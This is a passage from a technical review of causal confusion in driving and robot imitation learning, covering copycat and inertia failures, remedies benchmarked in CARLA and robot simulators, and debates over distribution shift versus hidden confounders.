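- ℓ(F(e), aₜ) is the ordinary cloning loss.
- ℓ(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁) is the adversary's error. Because of the minus sign, the encoder lowers V by making this error larger, while the adversary raises V by making it smaller. The number α sets how much this contest counts.
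- KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I)) is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread for each feature, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. KL measures how far the distribution is from standard random noise, so every bit of information in the features has a price, set by λ.

On Walker2D, the full method raised the reward from 592 to 1,296. The information bottleneck without an adversary reached 962, about half of that gain. A version whose adversary was not given the present action did just as well as the full method, at 1,310. Target-conditioning made a clearer difference on Hopper, where the full method scored 1,086, compared with 322 without target-conditioning and 293 for the plain clone. Nothing helped much on Humanoid, where the reward rose from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963.

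DAgger, which queries an expert, did better still when given enough queries. On Walker2D, it scored 701 with 100 queries, well below the adversary's score, but 2,170 with 1,000 queries, close to the expert's 2,428.

On Hopper, with the target-conditioned adversary alone, the features contained no more information about the previous action than the present action did by itself. The policy's error in predicting the expert's next action on held-out data was ten times the plain clone's, yet the policy earned more than twice the reward. Across the six tasks, the full method made actions less predictable and raised rewards. On Reacher and Walker2D, the actions became harder to predict than the expert's own. A lower score on the copying test is not always better, because an erratic policy would also score low.

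The policies for these robots took a short list of joint positions as input. For policies that work from images, Wen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the improvement was "not significant yet". In 2022 tests in CARLA, policies trained with the adversary completed 31.2% of routes in dense traffic, compared with 34.1% for plain cloning. Chuang and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training two opposed networks on such large inputs.

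### Changing what earns a good score

Three later methods from overlapping teams avoid the contest between networks. Each makes copying a less rewarding solution during training.

The simplest remedy gives more weight to the frames where copying the last action fails. In 2021, Wen and colleagues first trained a small network to predict the expert's action from past actions alone, without images. They labeled the frames where this network made large errors, such as when a light turns green, as "keyframes". In the CARLA version, every keyframe received the same larger weight in the cloning loss, while other frames kept a weight of 1. In the red-light example, counting the one moment of change ten times would raise the copying rule's penalty from 1 to 10. The imperfect light-watching policy's penalty would stay at about 4 if it got the moment of change right, so training would now favor it.

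The choice of which frames to reweight matters more than reweighting itself. When the researchers used boosting, a standard technique that gives extra weight to the examples a policy gets wrong, success in CARLA fell to 3%. Their own method, which gives extra weight to keyframes, also depends on the size of the weight, although they found good settings easily and could reuse them across many tasks. If the weight is far too small, little changes. If it is far too large, the policy learns too little from ordinary driving and sometimes cannot stay in its lane. Faulty labels could also receive a high weight, because a recording error looks like a sudden change of action, but the researchers did not encounter this problem.

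| Policy's input and training | Success with speed reading | Success without speed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Newest frame only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several frames, plain cloning | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several frames, keyframes weighted | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Several frames, DAgger with 120,000 queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |

When the policy had a speed reading, keyframe weighting only brought its performance back to that of a single-frame policy. Wen and colleagues suggest that the car's own speed was most of the useful information in this benchmark's past frames. Without the reading, the past frames gave the policy information it could not get elsewhere, and keyframe weighting outperformed both kinds of plain clone.

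Priming, a 2022 method from Wen and colleagues, gives the network a better shortcut than copying its last action. A first module makes a rough prediction of the action from the newest frame alone, and the main module receives that prediction along with the full history. The main module can still copy the previous action, but it now has an easy starting point that cannot contain that action. In theory, this helps because networks tend to settle on simple functions of their inputs.

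In a small experiment, the researchers trained a network on points from a curve containing x⁵, over a range where a curve containing x⁴ looks almost the same. When they supplied x⁴ as an extra, priming input, the network followed the x⁴ curve outside that range, although all its training labels came from the x⁵ curve. Priming can evidently steer a network towards the wrong answer as well as the right one, and the researchers acknowledge that a badly chosen input could do harm.

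In CARLA, priming raised the success rate from 34.1% to 49.3%. Timeouts, which include cars that never restart, fell from 36.1 to 12.0 per 100 routes. The extra network alone does not explain the gain, because the success rate was only 37.1% when the first module received the full history instead of the newest frame.

Chuang and colleagues trained a memory module to predict the change in action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, from the full history, instead of the action itself. At the red light, this change is zero on every frame but one, and knowing the previous action barely helps identify that frame. A separate policy module then combines the memory module's features, mₜ, with the newest frame to predict the action. Training signals from the policy module do not flow back into the memory module, which would otherwise start storing the previous action again.

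The justification is a short piece of information theory. Ideally, the features would carry as much information as possible about the present action beyond what the previous action already gives, a quantity written I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). H stands for entropy, or remaining uncertainty. By definition,

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(aₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(aₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Once the previous action is known, the present action and the change determine each other, so rₜ can replace aₜ in both terms. Dropping aₜ₋₁ from the last term can only increase the uncertainty there, which gives

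I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

The first term on the right depends only on the data. Training the features to predict the change lowers the second term, which raises the guaranteed minimum for the quantity of interest. Chuang and colleagues point out that the features may still contain some information about the previous action.

### Results in simulated traffic

The two 2022 papers used the same CARLA benchmark, with dense traffic and no speed input, and report identical figures for the methods they both tested. Each figure is the mean and standard deviation across three trained policies.

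| Method | Routes completed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Newest frame only | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| Adversary | 31.2 ± 5.2 |
| Several frames, plain cloning | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| Randomly erased history | 35.6 ± 3.5 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 ± 6.2 |
| DAgger, 150,000 labelled steps | 42.7 ± 5.7 |
| Priming | 49.3 ± 3.6 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52.0 ± 2.3 |

Recorded data alone can therefore considerably reduce the problem. The best two methods beat DAgger here, even though DAgger can query an expert, but they lost to it on some of the simulated robots. In a town not seen in training, predicting the change raised the number of completed routes from 15.3 to 25.7.

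The ranking near the top is less certain. The difference between priming and predicting the change is within the spread of a few training runs. Plain cloning without a speed reading scored 25.7 in 2021 and 34.1 in 2022, a shift about as large as the gain from keyframe weighting. Chuan Wen and Yang Gao also co-authored all four papers that proposed or tested these methods in CARLA, so the results in the table are not independent.

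Chuang and colleagues also retrained their system with the memory module predicting the previous action, which the module was meant to leave out. Success was still 47.0%, compared with 52.0% for the full method and 34.1% for plain cloning. This complicates their explanation, because much of the improvement may come from handling the newest frame in a separate stream, as priming also does.

None of the methods cures the copying. About half the routes still ended in failure, though not always because of copying. In the test with frozen frames, the policy that learned to predict changes still switched to "stop" in 16.2% of cases, compared with 23.0% for keyframe weighting and 40.9% for the plain clone. Other CARLA systems of the time drove better overall, but Chuang and colleagues used an older network to isolate the copying.

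### What later work kept

By 2025, driving researchers still cited these remedies but were developing other methods. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* lists ChauffeurNet's erased trail and priming among earlier answers to causal confusion. It changes the training target instead, replacing the human's path with the centre line of the lane where possible.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) objected to how others had tested their cures. In ordinary recordings, the past second of driving largely determines the next few, so a planner can score well by continuing its past motion. They took scenes from Waymo's public data, kept the same second of history, and assigned new destinations that required a turn, a lane change or driving straight on. A planner that only continues its past motion will miss many of these destinations. They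 also mention erased trails and a penalty on leaked past actions as existing remedies, but they compare pure imitation with imitation plus reinforcement learning.

Researchers have continued to use the copying test, mainly in work on robot arms. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied it to two kinds of policy. When policies output a single best guess, their actions were still easier to predict from earlier ones than the demonstrator's were. Diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence of actions, had the opposite fault, as their actions depended on earlier ones far less than the demonstrator's did. Jitter from the random starting point could explain part of that. Torne and colleagues treated it as forgetting and trained the policy to reproduce its past actions along with the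 future ones, which is the reverse of what the adversary does. In simulation, this improved performance by more than 60% on average over the same policies without it.

Others have had mixed results with that method. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that policies trained to predict past actions do not always benefit from longer histories. It attributes part of the earlier success instead to training the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freezing it. But in *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that freezing made their policies substantially worse.

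Mark and colleagues also tested the method on four tasks with real robot arms. Plain cloning with a history succeeded in 12.8% of trials on average, slightly below the 14.4% for policies that received only the current images. Predicting past actions raised the average to 31.8%, but the gains were uneven. Success on swapping mugs rose from 5% to 40%, while success on searching drawers for a key stayed at zero. Their own method, which replaces the full history with a few key moments chosen by a vision-language model, reached 53.6%.

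Mark and colleagues then used a simulated task of entering a password on buttons. They trained the network to report how many buttons it had already pressed, which is exactly what it needs to remember. The network became better at counting on new expert recordings but much worse on its own attempts, and its success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. They conclude that adjusting the loss cannot make up for histories missing from the demonstrations. On the mug task, plain cloning with a history matched their method once it had enough demonstrations.

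## Why do some learned drivers stop and never start again?

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies that received one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command, but no earlier frames. Some of them stopped, for instance at a red light, and failed to set off again when the way was clear, which the researchers called the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary from one frame to the next, so a policy can learn that low speed means no throttle. Unlike the copycat problem, which requires some trace of the previous action, the inertia problem can arise from the current speed alone.

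### Why zero throttle fits the data

The car in the earlier example waits 30 seconds at a red light and logs 10 frames a second, so about 300 of its frames are at zero speed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the driver's throttle is 0 in 299 of them and, say, 0.6 in the last one, when the light has turned green.

A policy that sees only the speed has to give the same output, c, for all 300 frames. Codevilla and colleagues trained their policies on absolute error. For any c between 0 and 0.6, the total absolute error is

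299c + (0.6 − c) = 0.6 + 298c

This is smallest when c = 0. The constant that minimises absolute error is the median, so this policy would press the throttle only if the driver did so in more than half of the frames at that speed. Squared error would give the mean instead, which is 0.6 / 300 = 0.002, too little to move a car.

When the policy drives, zero speed leads to zero throttle, so the car never moves.

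A policy that also receives the camera image could get the last frame right, because the light is green. But this would reduce the average error by only 0.002 per frame. The log also has just one example of a stationary car at a green light, because the driver sets off as soon as the light changes. Other recordings may contain many green lights, but mostly seen from a moving car.

Removing the speed input causes other problems, as with the single-frame policy that kept accelerating on straight roads. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes another in a planner that does not receive the car's speed. In one CARLA scenario, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car. The planner slows the car as it approaches, but once the vehicle is less than 6 metres away, the planner predicts driving at 36 km/h, even though the car may already have stopped.

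### More recordings and more stalling

To measure the problem, Codevilla and colleagues built a CARLA benchmark called NoCrash. The policy attempts 25 drives between set start and end points on empty streets, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision. The researchers counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

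The demonstrations came from a scripted expert driving in a single town. The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of its driving, with four training runs for each amount. The share of drives that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best success rate in most settings.

A breakdown for empty streets, where the car has no traffic to wait for, shows where the extra data did harm:

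| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Training town, new weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

Timeouts include cars stuck because of inertia, but also cars that are late for other reasons. The large increase, from 6% to 28% in regular traffic, occurs only when both the town and the weather are new.

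The red-light arithmetic does not predict this increase. The 10 hours were a subset of the 100, so the proportion of stationary frames was probably similar in both. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the increase to the lack of variety mentioned earlier. All the recordings came from one small town. A policy overfitted to that town may get little useful information from an unfamiliar image, and would then have to rely more on the speed reading.

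General caution at traffic lights does not explain the stalling either. On empty streets in the new town and weather, the 100-hour policy crossed 78% of lights on red, compared with 64% for the 10-hour policy.

Chance also affects how often a policy stops needlessly. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger and ran out of time more often. If researchers train only one policy with a proposed fix and one without it, they can therefore mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the fix.

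### Predicting speed from the image

To remedy this, Codevilla and colleagues added a second task during training. Their network, CILRS, turns the camera image into a list of features. One branch combines these features with the measured speed to choose the steering, throttle and brake. Another branch predicts the car's speed from the image features alone.

This second branch forces the features to include visual cues to how fast a car would be going, such as open road, bends and the state of a traffic light. This is meant to make the control branch rely less on the measured speed. The control branch still receives that speed, however, so the network can still use the shortcut.

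In the new town and weather, the speed branch raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In the same town with familiar weather, success on empty streets rose only from 60% to 66%. These figures are averages over repeated test drives, which does not remove variation due to the training seed. They also measure overall success rather than inertia, and Codevilla and colleagues report that cars still stalled with the branch in place.

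### The trade between stalling and crashing

A policy can avoid inertia by pressing the throttle more, but it may then hit more cars. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures inertia and collisions together.

Their system chooses the path and the speed separately. An existing imitation-trained planner supplies the path. For the speed, a β-VAE compresses an overhead picture of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers. De Haan and colleagues used the same kind of network to separate the features of game screens. A statistical test then keeps only the numbers whose past values help predict the car's future speed. Two passed, and both had to do with the cars in front and behind. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of these two numbers. The car's own speed is not an input, which removes the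 direct link between being stopped and staying stopped.

Samsami and colleagues used Granger causality, which tests whether one variable helps predict another. It identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed, and their speed predictor received no information about traffic lights. They argue that this hardly matters in busy towns, because there is usually another car ahead at a light. Still, the predictor can respond to the car ahead moving off but not to the light turning green.

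They tested each policy on 100 CARLA tasks in each of two towns, and counted inertia when the car had almost no speed for at least 15 seconds before the timeout:

| Policy | Inertia, town 1 | Collisions, town 1 | Inertia, town 2 | Collisions, town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing planner at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| Existing planner | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
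| The same, using all 128 numbers | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| The same, with features less separated | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

The car at constant speed would score very well on a measure of stalling because it never stops, while the version with poorly separated features would score very well on a measure of collisions because it is usually stuck and so rarely hits anything.

The Causal Imitative Model reduces both inertia and collisions relative to the existing planner, but the search for causes contributes little to this, and the compression into separate features matters far more. Using all 128 numbers instead of searching gives nearly the same total of failures, with slightly less inertia and slightly more collisions. The search did help when the researchers adapted the speed predictor to a third town with only 100 new samples, where collisions were 9% with the search and 16% without it.

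### Teaching the network why the expert stopped

In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues kept the speed input and gave the network more information about stopping. Their policy receives the camera image, the car's speed, and its previous steering, throttle and brake. The first stage of the network must predict whether the expert is stopping for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. It stores the result in a "state token", a short list of numbers that starts out as the car's speed and previous controls. The second stage uses the token and the image to set the new controls.

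The training error for the first stage is the stop/go loss, which averages three absolute differences:

(|S_light − Ŝ_light| + |S_pedestrian − Ŝ_pedestrian| + |S_vehicle − Ŝ_vehicle|) / 3

Each S is a number between 0 and 1 that the simulator recorded for the expert, and each Ŝ is the network's prediction. At the red light in the earlier example, S_light is 1 while the light is red and falls to 0 when the light changes. To do well on this part of the loss, the network has to identify why the car is stationary, since detecting that it is stationary is no longer enough.

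On NoCrash, in the training town and weather, inertia failures fell from 17% to 1% on empty streets, from 9% to 1% in regular traffic, and from 16% to 6% in dense traffic, compared with a single-stage network that has no stop/go loss. For new weather, the paper reports a fall from 40% to 8% on empty streets, but 40% cannot be a share of all drives, because the paper also reports that the single-stage policy completed 72% of them. Its separate breakdown of failures shows timeouts falling from 20% to 4%, which is a more reliable figure.

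Removing only the stop/go loss cut success in regular traffic from 90% to 56%. Keeping that loss but replacing the car's speed and previous controls with random numbers cut success to 50%. In this design, information about the car's own motion helped as long as the network also learned the reasons for stopping. However, ordinary recordings of human driving do not include those reasons, so somebody would have to label them.

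Cultrera and colleagues also inspected 50 drives in which the car still got stuck at traffic lights. They took the part of the image the network weighted most and searched the training data for the parts with the most similar features. In 56% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light, and in another 18% they contained a pedestrian crossing. They conclude that many apparent cases of inertia are failures of perception, in which the network represents a green light much as it represents a red one.

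The compared features come from the image alone, before the speed enters the network, so the speed reading cannot have produced the resemblance. But the two explanations may still have a common cause. If the recordings contain few stationary cars at green lights, training does little to make the network distinguish those images from the many with red lights. A more direct test would keep the image of a stuck car fixed and give the policy a false speed. If the policy then pressed the throttle, the low speed reading had been keeping the car stopped.

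### A rule that makes the car creep

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a rule that gets a stopped car moving again. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) adds such a rule to a policy that combines cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, the rule sets a target speed of 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds. The car can creep forward at most about 6 metres, and the policy may resume driving once it has a slightly different view. The researchers chose 55 seconds because it is longer than they expected a red light to last.

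Creeping forward blindly could make the car hit the vehicle ahead, so the rule does nothing if the LiDAR detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car. This check does not detect the colour of a traffic light, so the only protection against running a red light is the long wait before the car creeps.

Chitta and colleagues measured the rule's effect on 36 CARLA routes with heavy traffic and an average length of 1.5 kilometres. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with every offence. Each route's driving score is its infraction score multiplied by the percentage of the route completed.

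| Speed input | Creeping rule | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78.3% | 0.63 | 46.4 |
| No | Yes | 92.3% | 0.62 | 56.7 |
| Yes | No | 64.3% | 0.65 | 37.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.2% | 0.52 | 45.4 |

Adding the speed input made the policy complete less of each route, as the inertia account predicts. But the creeping rule also helped a lot when the policy had no speed input, so Chitta and colleagues infer that something besides the speed reading contributes to inertia, perhaps an imbalance in the training data. The policy might also detect from a single image that the car is stationary, for example because another car's bumper is right in front of it.

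The second row comes from the best of three training runs, so it overstates the typical result. But even the worst run completed 90.7% of the route on average, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the 14-point gain from creeping.

Cars get stuck for other reasons too. The rule-based expert that supplied TransFuser's demonstrations got blocked 0.13 times per kilometre, slightly more often than TransFuser at 0.10. A safety rule can also cause stalling. When Chitta and colleagues applied the LiDAR check all the time instead of only during creeping, route completion on CARLA's secret test routes fell from 73.8% to 58.6%.

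*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes a later version of TransFuser in which the network assigns a probability to each of the four speeds the expert used (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h). The car then aims for the average of these speeds, weighted by their probabilities. This reduced collisions compared with always choosing the most likely speed, but it would not by itself get the car moving in the red-light example. A policy whose only input was the speed would give "go" a probability of 1 in 300, so even if "go" meant 29 km/h, the target would be about 0.1 km/h.

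### Whether current policies still stall

Some end-to-end policies still spend much of their time in CARLA stationary. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran eight published models on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes that each feature one difficult situation. They counted a car as stationary for each second its speed stayed at or below 0.1 metres per second.

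| Model | Time stationary | Routes driven successfully |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 17.9% |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 11.0% |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 71.2% |
| CaRL (learned by trial and error) | 24.8% | 57.3% |
| Orion | 23.1% | 51.1% |
| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | 20.4% | 91.2% |
| TransFuser v6 | 19.8% | 85.9% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 70.0% |

These figures include proper stops, so they do not measure inertia. PDM-Lite gives a rough idea of how much waiting the routes require, since it follows hand-written rules, has direct access to the simulator's data and completes most routes. TransFuser v6 stands still for about the same share of the time. VAD and UniAD, two older designs, stand still more than twice as much and seldom finish a route. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report that weaker models often get stuck.

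*LEAD* (2025) introduces TransFuser v6 and attributes its gains to reducing the differences between what the expert knows and what the learner can see. TransFuser v6 has a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive, so it is unlikely to stall often there. But neither that score nor its stationary time shows whether a creeping rule would help it. Finding out would require comparing the same policy with and without the rule, as Chitta and colleagues did.

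Long drives alone are weak evidence that a policy has avoided this problem. Kieto (2026) reports in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* that a small cloned network with the car's speed among its inputs drove for hours without intervention. However, it was alone on the road, its expert ignored traffic lights, and the driver was braking in only 2% of the training examples. The policy therefore had little chance to learn from the recordings that a stopped car stays stopped, and little reason to stop during the tests.

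Policies trained without imitation can also get stuck. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves became blocked in 17% of CARLA scenarios.

The usual scores can hide the problem or reward a bad remedy. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured time spent stationary, so the models that got stuck most were rated the most comfortable. The driving score can instead favor policies that keep moving. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested policies in a corridor blocked by two parked cars. A policy that forced its way through, hitting the cars, averaged 52.2, while policies that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Tuning a remedy for inertia to raise that score could therefore produce a car that pushes through obstacles.

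All of these results come from simulators, and none of the studies traces a car stalling on a public road to inertia. From the outside, a car that has learned to stay still looks the same as one that has mistaken a green light for a red one or is obeying a safety rule. To tell these cases apart, the car's maker would need to run a copy of the policy on the car's logged inputs with the recorded speed changed.

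## Is the fault a mistaken cause or missing data?

Spencer and colleagues object that nothing in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues was confounded in the technical sense, because the recordings contained the supposed confounder, the previous observation and action. They attribute the failures to distribution shift, made worse because each action affects the next input. If they are right, suitable data and a capable enough network would fix the problem without a search for causes.

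### When the recordings already contain the answer

An input X and an action A are unconfounded if p(A | X) equals p(A | do(X)), so that observing the input and setting it give the same answer. In the invented brake-light log, these differ widely for the light alone, at 97% and 5%. But the policy also sees the pedestrian, so X should include both. The 600 frames then divide as follows:

| Pedestrian in the road | Brake light | Frames | Driver brakes |
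|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 29 | Always |
| Yes | Off | 1 | Always |
| No | On | 1 | Never |
| No | Off | 569 | Never |

The driver brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian, whatever the light shows. Rewiring the light would not change when the driver brakes, so nothing is confounded. A policy that looked up the answer in this table would drive correctly. But training on average error does little to make a network learn the table, because following the light gives the wrong answer in only two frames out of 600.

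Behaviour cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network that could represent the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the fault to limited data or to a network that cannot represent that policy.

The coverage condition is essential because if the log had no frame with a pedestrian present and the light off, more recordings of the same kind would never show which of the two matters. The dispute is partly about terminology, since de Haan and colleagues themselves present causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift. The practical disagreement is over whether to remove misleading inputs or correct the mix of situations in the training data.

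### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the policy can represent the expert and whether the expert visits, at least occasionally, every state the learner will reach. A policy can represent the expert if some setting of its adjustable numbers reproduces the expert's action in every state.

Their bounds use two new quantities, C and u. C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. If the learner spends 1% of its time in a state where the expert spends 0.1%, the ratio for that state is 10. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. As before, T is the number of decisions and ε is the error rate.

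| Regime | Policy can represent the expert | Expert visits every state the learner reaches | Bound on extra cost of plain cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | Falls to zero with enough data | More data and a flexible network |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes | TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | Reweight the recordings with a simulator, for a bound of uTε |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε | Have the expert label the learner's own situations, for a bound of uTε |

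In the easy regime, the expert's coverage does not matter because a policy that makes no errors never leaves the situations the expert visits.

For the earlier drive of 1,000 decisions with an error rate of one in a thousand, if C is 10 and u is 5, the bound for plain cloning in the Goldilocks regime is 1,000 × 10 × 5 × 0.001 = 50, compared with 1,000 in the hard regime. Either remedy would reduce it to 5. This comparison somewhat favors the remedies, because ε is measured on the expert's situations for plain cloning but on the learner's situations for the remedies. A network of limited capacity may make more errors on the learner's situations.

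The bounds also depend on whether mistakes are reversible. In a toy problem from Spencer and colleagues, recovering from an error takes k steps. Expert labelling keeps the performance gap with the expert on the order of kTε, but their own method can do as badly as plain cloning. If recovery is impossible, as after a collision, the gap can reach T²ε with any method.

### Reweighting old recordings

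Their method for the Goldilocks regime is ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). It needs the original recordings and a simulator, but no further answers from the expert. In its simplest form, it runs the current policy in the simulator to find out which situations the policy gets into, then retrains on the recordings with a weighted loss:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ r(oᵢ) · ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

The weight r(oᵢ) is how often the learner is in situation oᵢ divided by how often the expert is. ALICE repeats the cycle and keeps the weighted examples from earlier rounds.

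In the red-light example, the car is stationary at a green light in only one of the log's 400 frames. A policy that copies its last action would remain stopped, so it would spend 100 frames stationary at green in a simulated run of the same length. That frame therefore gets a weight of 100, and the copying rule's penalty rises from 1 to 100. The imperfect policy that uses the light and misreads 1% of frames would have a penalty of about 4, so training now favours it. Keyframe weighting has a similar effect without a simulator.

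Reweighting cannot help if the recordings contain no such frame. The true ratio is also unknown in practice, so Spencer and colleagues estimate it, often raising the estimate to a power between 0 and 1 to limit extreme weights. Any remaining error in the estimate adds to the bound.

Spencer and colleagues report no driving or benchmark results for ALICE, because plain cloning already did almost as well as the expert on the standard tasks they tried. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper, against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, against the expert's 4,487. Adding the previous action to the input did no harm on MountainCar, one of the tasks where de Haan and colleagues had found it harmful. On Walker2D, the average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 with this addition, although results varied widely between runs. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks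 belong to the easy regime and cannot show the compounding errors seen in real robots. They only speculate that real-world problems are often in the Goldilocks regime.

### When the expert knows something the recordings omit

Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if a cause of the expert's actions is missing from the learner's input. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example in which the human driver hears other cars' horns but the learner has only visual data. If the driver stops because of a horn, the recording shows a car stopping for no visible reason.

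A policy trained on such recordings can reasonably learn that a stopped car probably has a reason to be stopped. When the policy later stops by mistake, it treats its own stop as evidence of a reason and stays stopped. In *Shaking the foundations*, a study of sequence models, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of error a self-delusion. Sequence models predict the next item in a series from the earlier ones, as language models do.

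The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize. That is correct as long as the expert chooses. If the model chooses, it has to guess, and its chance of finding the prize is one half. But it predicts a prize with certainty because it treats its own guess as if the expert had made it.

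Ortega and colleagues also give an example with five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. If the model plays machine 3 and gets nothing, the odds that machine 3 rather than machine 1 is the best should fall to a third of their previous value (0.25/0.75). But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in machine 3 each time it plays that machine and loses.

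In two of the three 20-round runs shown in the paper, a model reasoning this way mostly played a wrong machine. Treating the model's own actions as interventions corrects this by removing the factor of six, which leaves only the evidence from the payouts. All three runs with this correction ended mostly on the best machine.

More recordings do not fix the delusion, because even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and outcomes would come from an expert who knew the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues instead let the model act during training, while an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the action they would take at each step. This resembles DAgger, but the researchers point out that DAgger was originally meant to correct distribution shift, which would not affect a perfect predictor of the expert. The bias from hidden facts remains however good the predictor is, unless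 the observations reveal the hidden fact clearly enough to make the bias negligible.

### When history can reveal what is hidden

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ask when a learner can work out the hidden fact as it goes along. Sanjiban Choudhury and Drew Bagnell co-authored both this paper and the objection to de Haan and colleagues, so the two positions are compatible. The later paper classifies the experiments of de Haan and colleagues as cases of distribution shift and treats missing information as a separate problem.

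In their version of the slot-machine task, the learner receives feedback that is sometimes wrong. They varied how often the feedback and the expert were wrong, and checked whether the learner still made more mistakes than the expert after 2,000 steps. A learner that treated its past actions as its own matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. A learner that treated its past actions as the expert's did well at some settings and failed at others, and a small change in the settings could switch it between success and failure. In a failing case, it chose a machine at random and repeated that choice, so it was right only one time in five.

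Cloning succeeded over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. If the expert often picks a wrong machine, each choice is weaker evidence of which machine is best, so the learner's own choices mislead it less. The expert's mistakes also make the recorded situations more like those the learner gets into.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained on the results of its own actions can eventually match the expert's average performance if its history eventually reveals the hidden fact and its early mistakes are recoverable. The guarantee for cloning depends on the sum of all errors, including early ones that the learner never makes up for on some problems. The history might reveal a slippery road, since the car can detect it for as long as it lasts, but not a horn that sounds once and leaves no trace.

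They also tested this on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The HalfCheetah learner saw only whether it was above or below the target, and the Ant learner saw the target only from step 200. Giving the learner five steps of history made plain cloning worse on average, but caused no sharp decline with DAgger. They are therefore sceptical of remedies for the copycat problem that use recorded data alone, and doubt that gains in simulation necessarily carry over to real-world problems. Their theorem shows that such methods lack a general guarantee, not that those gains were illusory.

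### What recordings can still recover

Recordings affected by a hidden cause can still be useful. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) considers disturbances such as wind, which alter the expert's recorded actions for several moments in a row. The wind also affects where the vehicle ends up, so a clone can learn the wind's effect as if it were part of the expert's policy. The method uses earlier states as instruments, which are variables that help predict the present state but are unrelated to the present disturbance. It predicts the present state from them, then learns the expert's action from that prediction.

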